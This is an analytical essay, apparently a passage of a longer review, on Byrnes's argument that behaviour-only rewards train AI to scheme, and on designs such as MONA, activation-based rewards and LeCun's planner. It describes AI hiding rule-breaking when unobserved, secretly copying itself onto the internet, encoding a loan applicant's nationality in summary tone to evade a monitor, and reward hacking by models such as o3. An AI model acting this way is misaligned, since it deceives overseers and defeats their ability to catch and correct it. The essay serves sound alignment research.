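He uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do great harm. In his main example, an AI in a laboratory would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it, and the copy would gather money and power. Such an AI still counts as scheming even if it always behaves well because it never finds a chance to escape. Good behaviour under observation therefore can't refute the claim. A test would have to change what the AI believes about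 its situation, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

The argument is mainly about what Byrnes calls "brain-like AGI", a system that could invent technologies or run large projects by methods similar to the brain's. Nobody has built such a system yet, but he expects it to learn from reward and to plan with a world model. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that its safety problems would resemble MuZero's more than a language model's.

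### The premises and a small example

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on visible conduct.
2. Overseers miss some misconduct.
3. Training favours whatever rule best predicts reward, which here is "do not get caught" and not "do not do it".
4. An agent that plans can apply this rule to situations it never met in training.

Suppose an agent gets 100 chances to break a rule during training. Each breach gains it 1 point, perhaps because faking a test result saves time. Overseers would catch 90 of the 100 breaches and deduct 5 points for each one caught.

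| Policy | Gains | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always break it | 100 | −450 | −350 |
| Break it only when unseen | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With these penalties, obedience scores much higher than constant rule-breaking, but breaking the rule only when unseen scores highest. Raising the penalty to 50 points lowers the total for constant rule-breaking to −4,400 and leaves the other two totals unchanged. Catching 99 breaches instead of 90 reduces what unseen rule-breaking gains over obedience from 10 points to 1.

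This assumes that the agent can tell which breaches will go unseen. If it has no idea, each breach has a 90 per cent chance of a penalty and is worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points on average, so the agent does best to obey. If it believes that a particular breach will go unseen with probability *q*, the breach is worth

1 − 5(1 − q)

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.8. With a penalty of 50 points, *q* must be above 0.98. Heavy penalties therefore do work against an agent that is bad at predicting its overseers, but they lose their effect as its predictions improve.

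Overseers almost certainly miss some misconduct, especially if misconduct includes flattery and leaving out an awkward detail. The claim about what training favours is less certain. Byrnes himself says that reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible policy. The Sokoban network could prefer a longer path even though every step reduced its reward, so small differences in reward do not always shape what a network pursues. But moving the coin in a few training levels changed the CoinRun agents' goal. A few unseen breaches might therefore be enough to teach concealment, or they might have no effect.

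Planning makes the learned rule dangerous. An agent that hides faked test results out of habit might never do anything else wrong, but one with a world model could work out that copying itself onto the internet would also benefit it if nobody noticed. Byrnes adds that a secret copy would help with almost any goal. It could buy computing power for an AI trying to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one trying to write a great scientific paper.

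In the comments, he compared such an AI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing playground equipment and then says he would like to go to outer space. The child means it, though he has never been near a rocket. The comparison makes it plausible that a preference can extend to things very different from the experiences that produced it. But a child who likes heights also has other preferences that hold him back, and an AI trained on many kinds of task might also have such preferences.

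### Whether punishment could teach real dislike

Byrnes disputes the suggestion that frequent punishment might lead an agent to dislike misconduct itself. He argues that training reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, because breaking them is sometimes rewarded, but reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" every time. He also does not think it would help to stage tempting opportunities and punish the agent for taking them, because the agent would learn to recognise staged opportunities and remain just as interested in real ones.

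He gives the example of someone who buys a bad scone, learns that this particular scone was bad, and still likes good scones. In December 2025 he added the example of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been caught and harshly punished by the guards. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave rather than wait for the police.

The prisoner is a poor comparison in one respect. He wanted to be free before he first tried to escape, for reasons unrelated to the punishments. An AI may have no such wish at the start of training, and would have to learn to like hidden rule-breaking from breaches that were rewarded. If overseers caught nearly everything while the AI was still weak, it might never develop that liking. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic because subtle breaches are rewarded from the beginning. This argument is convincing when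 people rate the AI's behaviour, since people often like flattery, but less so for a narrow task with thorough checks.

The experiments on reward hacking also give a mixed answer, since rewarded cheating spread to other misconduct in only some of the models.

Simplicity might also favour honesty, because "follow the rules" is simpler than a rule with an exception. Byrnes answers that existing programs already learn exceptions. MuZero's value function can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. He thinks an agent will default to the simpler of two rules only when its experience doesn't favour either, and an agent that has profited from unseen breaches has experience that favours the exception.

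However, the colour of a ghost is visible on the screen, while an agent has to infer whether an overseer will notice a violation. Early in training it may be unable to do this, and always following the rules would then earn more reward. Once the agent has stopped breaking rules, it no longer gets the experience that would teach it that unnoticed violations go unpunished. It could still discover this by planning, which is one reason the argument is stronger for agents with good world models.

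Another suggestion is to collect many more labelled examples of good and bad conduct, so that the reward model judges new cases correctly. Byrnes expects that an AI that can fool a person could also fool a network trained on that person's judgements. Such networks also give strange scores to unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit those inputs. Designers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but he thinks that would also stop the AI from having new ideas.

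To get round this, one commenter suggested that the reward model estimate its uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from each score. A promising but untried plan would then score badly until the agent had found a safe way to learn more about it. This might prevent some reckless experiments, but not familiar kinds of misconduct that the reward model scores as good with little uncertainty.

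### Rohin Shah's objections

In the comments, Rohin Shah, who had worked on the repeat of the CoinRun experiment, disputed several steps of the argument. He pointed out that any reward covers the agent's actions over some limited period. If a training episode lasts a day and a secret copy would need a month to be useful, no episode rewards making the copy. Shah thought the periods then used in training were too short for such schemes to earn reward.

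Byrnes accepted that this may describe existing systems but denied that it would hold for brain-like AI. People make plans that last for decades. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because many valuable tasks depend on long memory.

A short episode removes the direct reward for long schemes, as Shah says, but it does not guarantee that the agent's goal will have the same time limit. "Do well by tonight" and "do well" earn the same reward in a one-day episode, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" did in CoinRun training. Byrnes's example of a child shows that a learner can form aims that span more time than its past experience. But a child also hears about careers from adults, so the example is weak evidence about what short-term rewards produce on their own.

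Shah's objection about overseers is more damaging. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes took this to mean that AI assistants would help catch misconduct, and replied that these assistants would be imperfect and might be scheming themselves. According to Shah, they need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them, which is still a high standard but much lower than perfection. He complained that Byrnes treated the hostile AI as perfectly capable while assuming that the helpful ones had flaws.

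Shah also suggested that developers could address the worry about untrustworthy assistants by starting with a human overseer who is not scheming, then using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the training of the next. He did not claim that this would clearly work.

The small example supports Byrnes's main point. If overseers miss the ten breaches by chance, the agent can't predict which ones they will miss, so it does best to obey. It gains from breaking rules only if overseers repeatedly miss the same kinds of breach. Human raters do have lasting blind spots, so Byrnes's premise is reasonable for them, but he has not shown that overseers who improve along with the agent would keep such blind spots long enough for it to learn to exploit them.

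Shah also objected to the word "doomed" when discussing one of Byrnes's lesser worries, that training meant to give an AI only short-term aims might accidentally give it long-term ones. Shah agreed that this could happen, but said the argument showed only that it might. Byrnes conceded this and moved that worry to a footnote. The summary at the top of his post still describes behaviour-only rewards in general as doomed to lead to scheming. That is too strong, because two of his premises describe tendencies whose strength nobody has measured in the kind of AI he has in mind.

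Byrnes made other changes by the end of July 2025. He had written that an AI would naturally progress, gradually, from flattery to manipulation to scheming. After Shah's comments, he granted that AI assistants might keep an AI of similar power from getting far in that progression, and he gave the passage less weight. After a comment from Jeremy Gillen, he corrected a sentence that wrongly implied that an AI must be able to form complicated preferences to be dangerous. He kept the central claim that imperfect overseers still train an AI to avoid getting caught.

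Byrnes has not resolved a difficulty raised in a further comment. If a reward based on inner states is also imperfect, an agent might learn to fake those states, and the same argument would apply. Byrnes partly agreed, and his conclusion says the post's main weakness is that it does not explain in detail how the argument fails for such rewards. So far he has given a reason to distrust imperfect rewards, but less reason to think that the problem comes from judging behaviour alone.

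### Why Byrnes sets language models apart

Chatbots already trained on human ratings do not appear to be planning coups, and Byrnes agrees that they probably are not. He thinks this kind of training makes a model more polite and relevant but adds little ability, and developers deliberately limit how far it can change the model. A weak learner that exploits an oddity in its reward may only write the word "bean" over and over. A chatbot also gets its reward soon after each answer, which leaves little room for long-term schemes.

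His other reason is that language models learn mostly by predicting text. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a current model does something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. People who write kindly usually go on being kind, and a model that imitates them picks up the same pattern. People also learn by watching others, but they act on what they learn only if they want to.

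Byrnes describes the later stages of training as selection among patterns the model has already learned from prediction. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 such patterns: 60 are pleasant and stay pleasant, 3 are pleasant until they have an opportunity for treachery, and 37 are rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the 37, but it can't distinguish the 60 from the 3, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1.

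He worries more about reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides, for example, whether a program runs or a maths answer is correct. He expects RLVR to increase the treacherous share because it selects for success by any means. He notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated, though the lies of OpenAI's o3 were obvious, and developers know how to train away obvious lies.

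*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the view that training a model on prediction shapes its later behaviour. Including text about misaligned AIs in that training could make the finished model less aligned. Adding artificial examples of AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations made it notably more aligned.

Byrnes explains the figure of 99 per cent by guessing how likely a model would be to produce a difficult mathematical proof after each stage of training. One can count the improvement in bits, each a doubling of the probability.

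| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on ratings | 1% | 3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 5 |

These guesses imply that prediction supplies about 95 per cent of the bits, which supports his claim about where most of the ability comes from. But RLVR raises the model's success rate from 1 per cent to almost a third, which most users would consider the larger change, so the contribution of reward is not small in practice.

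### How much reward contributes by late 2026

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called RLVR the major new stage of training to emerge in 2025. Its use has grown since. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), the training stages after prediction are becoming too resource-intensive for many researchers, much as prediction training did in early 2023.

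A few published figures show how developers divide their computing power:

- In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time, or 17 per cent of the total for a complete set of models. The researchers expect its share to grow.
- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards.
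- Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the company Cursor spent more computing power on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into the prediction training of the model underneath.

These shares do not directly measure what a model learned from reward. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes told podcast host Liron in early 2026 that even with equal computing power, RLVR would change a model much less than prediction training would. A model may write for several minutes to get a single pass-or-fail reward, which supplies at most one bit of information, while prediction training corrects it at every token.

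Byrnes also cited a study in which models trained with RLVR rarely found an answer that the earlier model would not have found in a thousand tries. That amounts to about ten bits of information, compared with hundreds or thousands from prediction. He warned that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best current methods. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* holds that more reinforcement learning lets models perform some tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

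The pace of progress also suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning has contributed a lot. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted this kind of training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also thinks that long chains of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have probably accelerated progress. The timing fits, but other changes in the same period could have contributed.

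Byrnes restated his position in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He argues that language models will either keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never move far beyond what people already know, or learn to pursue results by whatever works and become ruthless. The Google DeepMind agents that solved open mathematical problems had already gone beyond the human text they learned from, but Byrnes could reply that by "far beyond" he means whole new fields of knowledge, built up over many years. One commenter raised a third possibility, that a model that starts by imitating people might learn to pursue results and still keep roughly human goals.

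The division into bits may also be the wrong way to judge the danger. Learning to write a proof takes a lot of information, but learning to hide a breach may take very little, because a model has already picked up the idea from millions of stories about people who got away with something. Reward would only have to make the model act on it. Something like this may have happened to o3, which became much more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences during training. A model can therefore get most of its ability from text and still learn from reward to please its grader.

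Language models are closer to Byrnes's case than they were when he published the argument, because developers now reward them on a larger scale for the results of long tasks. How close they are depends more on whether the habits they learned from human text survive that training than on the share of computing power it uses, and the published shares don't show whether those habits survive.

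## Designs that do not rely on rewarding outward behaviour alone

If Byrnes is right that a capable agent learns to hide whatever its overseers punish, designers need to change what they reward or where they put the goal. Some researchers reward inner states. Others have an overseer judge each step before anyone knows its outcome, or keep the goal outside the learned network, where they can read and edit it. Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments.

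### Curiosity

Curiosity is the best-known reward for an inner state. In its simplest form, a program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error:

r = ‖predicted − observed‖²

A program can be rewarded for errors in its own predictions. Two programs can then move down the same corridor and earn different rewards, because one can already predict what is round the corner. As a program learns the corridor, its errors and reward shrink, so it explores elsewhere. Rewards of this kind helped programs to win Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare.

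In Keller and colleagues' comparison of artificial motives, curiosity was the strongest family overall. The best motive in the game Craftax multiplies a situation's novelty in the current episode by its novelty in the program's whole experience. After 500,000 steps of practice on the real task, a program that had already explored with this motive scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

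Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder, and he accepts that his argument about concealment applies to curiosity too. A program that seeks surprises gains as much from a secret experiment as from a permitted one. Designers have a strong reason to make programs curious, because curious programs learn more, but doing so gives the programs an aim that the designers do not want for its own sake. A program can also easily earn the reward for surprise without learning anything. It might watch a screen of random static indefinitely, because the static never becomes predictable.

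### Rewards for thoughts

Byrnes has more hope for rewards like those behind human compassion. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that follows instructions in the genes, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies the rewards and may contain a crude spider detector that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. But people also fear a spider they know is behind them. The genes cannot supply a detector for that knowledge, because each brain learns its own code for it.

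Byrnes's answer is a small learning system that predicts when the innate detector will fire. Let *p* be its prediction, and let *y* be 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it does not:

p ← p + α(y − p)

When someone sees a spider, *p* rises for whatever they are thinking, including the thought that a spider is near. The brainstem then reacts to a high *p* as if the spider were in view.

Ordinary learning would soon undo this. If the person shuts their eyes but keeps thinking about the spider, the detector does not fire. With α at 0.5, a prediction of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and then to 0.2, and people would learn that a spider out of sight is harmless. Byrnes proposes that the brain sets α to zero when a person is not attending to what they see, so the prediction still triggers fear but is not corrected.

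He thinks compassion works in a similar way. Innate detectors for faces and voices train a predictor that later responds to the mere thought of another person. When it responds, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so it can treat any feeling that arises as the other person's. The thought of a friend in pain then hurts, even if the friend is far away and nobody is watching. Someone with this drive would feel bad about harming a friend in secret, an effect that a reward based only on behaviour would leave out.

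In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls his accounts of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He suggests looking for the brain's signal for "thinking of a person" by tracing the connections that lead out of a known face detector. He thinks the circuit that produces compassion also produces spite towards people one hates, so engineers would not want to copy all of it. People who have these drives still lie and steal, which suggests the drives weaken the temptation to cheat in secret but do not remove it.

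### Rewards from a language model's activations

Nobody has built Byrnes's circuit into a machine, but some researchers have computed rewards from a language model's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire used this method to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B. They first had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's answers to factual questions by searching the web. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

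One pair of probes finds claims in an answer and estimates which are false. Gemma then must keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes score its retractions and corrections, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost $344,000.

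The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors initially, 13 from corrections that resolved errors, and 35 from putting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards. Much of the benefit did not need reward training, since the untrained model made roughly 30 per cent fewer false claims with the same monitor and its own corrections in the text.

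The probes also detected information that Gemma could not express in writing. Using them to pick the best of 256 corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade the same corrections in writing. But the monitor caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42 per cent of those badly.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. Training could not change this copy, which made the probes harder to evade. But two identical corrections would earn the same reward whatever the new model had computed while writing them, so by Byrnes's definition this is still a behaviour-only reward, even though it is calculated from a network's internal activity. The experiment is good evidence that activations can provide a useful reward with little compute,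 but it does not test whether rewarding a model based on its own activations makes it honest.

Other methods use the learner's own state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists one in which a model learns from internal signals without outside reward, and another that uses a score the model computes at the last token of its answer. A model that learns only from such signals could become more confident in its wrong answers, because it gets no outside feedback on which answers are right.

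Critics of Byrnes's argument pointed out that an inner signal can also be satisfied falsely. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training a model against a deception detector can produce either honesty or concealment, but that it reliably produced honesty when the penalty and the limit on how far the model could change were both strong enough.

### Approval before the outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that changes the timing of the reward without looking inside the network. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, disputed Byrnes's argument about scheming.

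Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. If an action sets up a trick that earns reward ten steps later, training strengthens the action only according to the overseer's approval, not that later reward.

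In one of the test environments, a program on a small grid is meant to push one block into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in. Each block in the hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the program can score higher by obstructing the camera's view with a block and then pushing two blocks into the hole.

Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 12. Suppose also that the overseer has never thought of the trick and sees a push towards the camera as a detour that leaves 6 steps of honest work. The first move then has these values:

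| First move | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95 |
| Towards the camera | 2 − 0.12 = 1.88 | −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93 |

Unlike ordinary training, MONA favours the honest move over the trick, even though the overseer does not know the trick exists. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this difference using data that the DeepMind researchers had released. Networks with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of games, while those with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

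The other two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests.

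In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant more gloomily than a Welsh one with the same finances. A monitor detected almost none of this, but the model's score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

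This experiment shows that ordinary training can reward a hidden code, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this influenced what it learned.

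Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to make two agents collude. The agents tried many ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the game could not show whether MONA helps.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A model can also gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The researchers advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be difficult with very capable systems.

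Approval must also not depend on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval of a summary on how well a frozen copy of the model performed with it. The model began hiding nationality in the summary's tone again, because the frozen copy also responded to tone. An overseer who asks better-informed people for predictions could have the same problem. Those people might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the method is illegitimate.

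Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and says that too little training may explain the failure. A program that can hardly do the task also has few chances to cheat, so this result is weak evidence either way.

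Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it gives up too much ability. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it gives up some. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct cheating in them.

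MONA can provably do better than imitation. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would get from each new situation, a perfectly trained program does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action at every step. An overseer may also recognise a good plan that they could not have invented. So MONA gives up only the good strategies that the overseer can't recognise beforehand. That may be a small loss in routine work, but in research it could include the discoveries people most want from AI.

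### An objective outside the model

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different separation in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, a world model learns by prediction what follows from each action. A separate cost module scores the predicted situations, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

C = Σ c(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

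Here *f* is the world model and *c* is the cost. The designers fix the basic costs, and learning cannot alter them. Unlike in MuZero, reward does not shape the model, so the same model can serve many goals.

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a short route that takes 5 seconds, with a 2 per cent chance of bumping into someone, or by a long route that takes 8 seconds, with a 0.1 per cent chance. It scores each route by adding the time in seconds to a weight times the chance of a bump, and takes the route with the lower score. With a weight of 100, the short route scores 5 + 2 = 7 and the long one 8 + 0.1 = 8.1, so the robot takes the short one. If the designer raises the weight to 1,000, the scores become 25 and 9, and the robot takes the long one. This change requires no retraining, and anyone can read the weight that caused it.

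Meta built part of this design in V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. The model learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting an abstract representation of missing parts rather than every pixel. Meta then trained it on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system predicts where many possible sequences of movements would lead, chooses the one that should end closest to the picture, makes the first movement and plans again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, without reward or training on those tasks.

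Dreamer-based programs have to train a new policy inside their model for each new task, whereas LeCun's planner can in principle start on the task at once. In practice, such planners often need help. Sommer and Schilling's planner, for example, needed a learned estimate of the remaining steps. LeCun's design includes a similar learned part, a critic that predicts future costs. Part of the objective is therefore stored in a trained network again, and like any stored value, the critic goes out of date when the designers change the costs.

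### Stating the objective

A designer can use a picture to show a robot where to put a cup, but can't use one to specify that nobody should be deceived. To include honesty in the cost function, the designer has to find what represents it in the world model. Byrnes describes a learned model as a huge collection of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". In his theory of social drives, he tries to explain how the brain solves this problem. He proposes that innate detectors label a few patterns while a real face or spider is in view.

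Designers could train a probe to label the patterns, but the planner's search would then favour situations that the probe mislabels. In the cup example, suppose the model wrongly gives the short route a 0.2 per cent chance of a bump. Even with the higher weight, the route's total is then only 5 + 2 = 7, so the robot takes it. It would also take that route if the model predicted the collision correctly but the probe did not label a crouching child as a person.

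A wider search makes both kinds of error worse, for the same reason that it led MuZero-style programs towards overrated moves. The separation still lets designers correct a mistake in the cost function in one place. They must find the mistake first, which is not easy if the terms in the formula don't mean what they appear to mean.

### How much of the network people must read

Rewarding a learner's own thoughts is the most demanding of these designs, because designers must find the right state inside the network and keep track of it while training changes the network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* says earlier work had not established how reward information is arranged in a model's internal states. Prasad and colleagues made the task easier by reading activations from a frozen copy of the model. After training, their probes worked equally well on the trained model's own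 activations, but they say longer training might change this.

MONA assumes that an overseer can understand each action well enough to judge it without interpreting the network's internals. As the loan summaries show, an overseer could miss a lot of information hidden in harmless-looking text. LeCun's design requires people to interpret the world model, but only for the things that the objective mentions. They would have to interpret almost nothing for a robot whose goal is a picture of a cup on a table, but if an agent must not deceive anyone, they would have to identify deception in the model's predictions, including forms of it that they had never seen.
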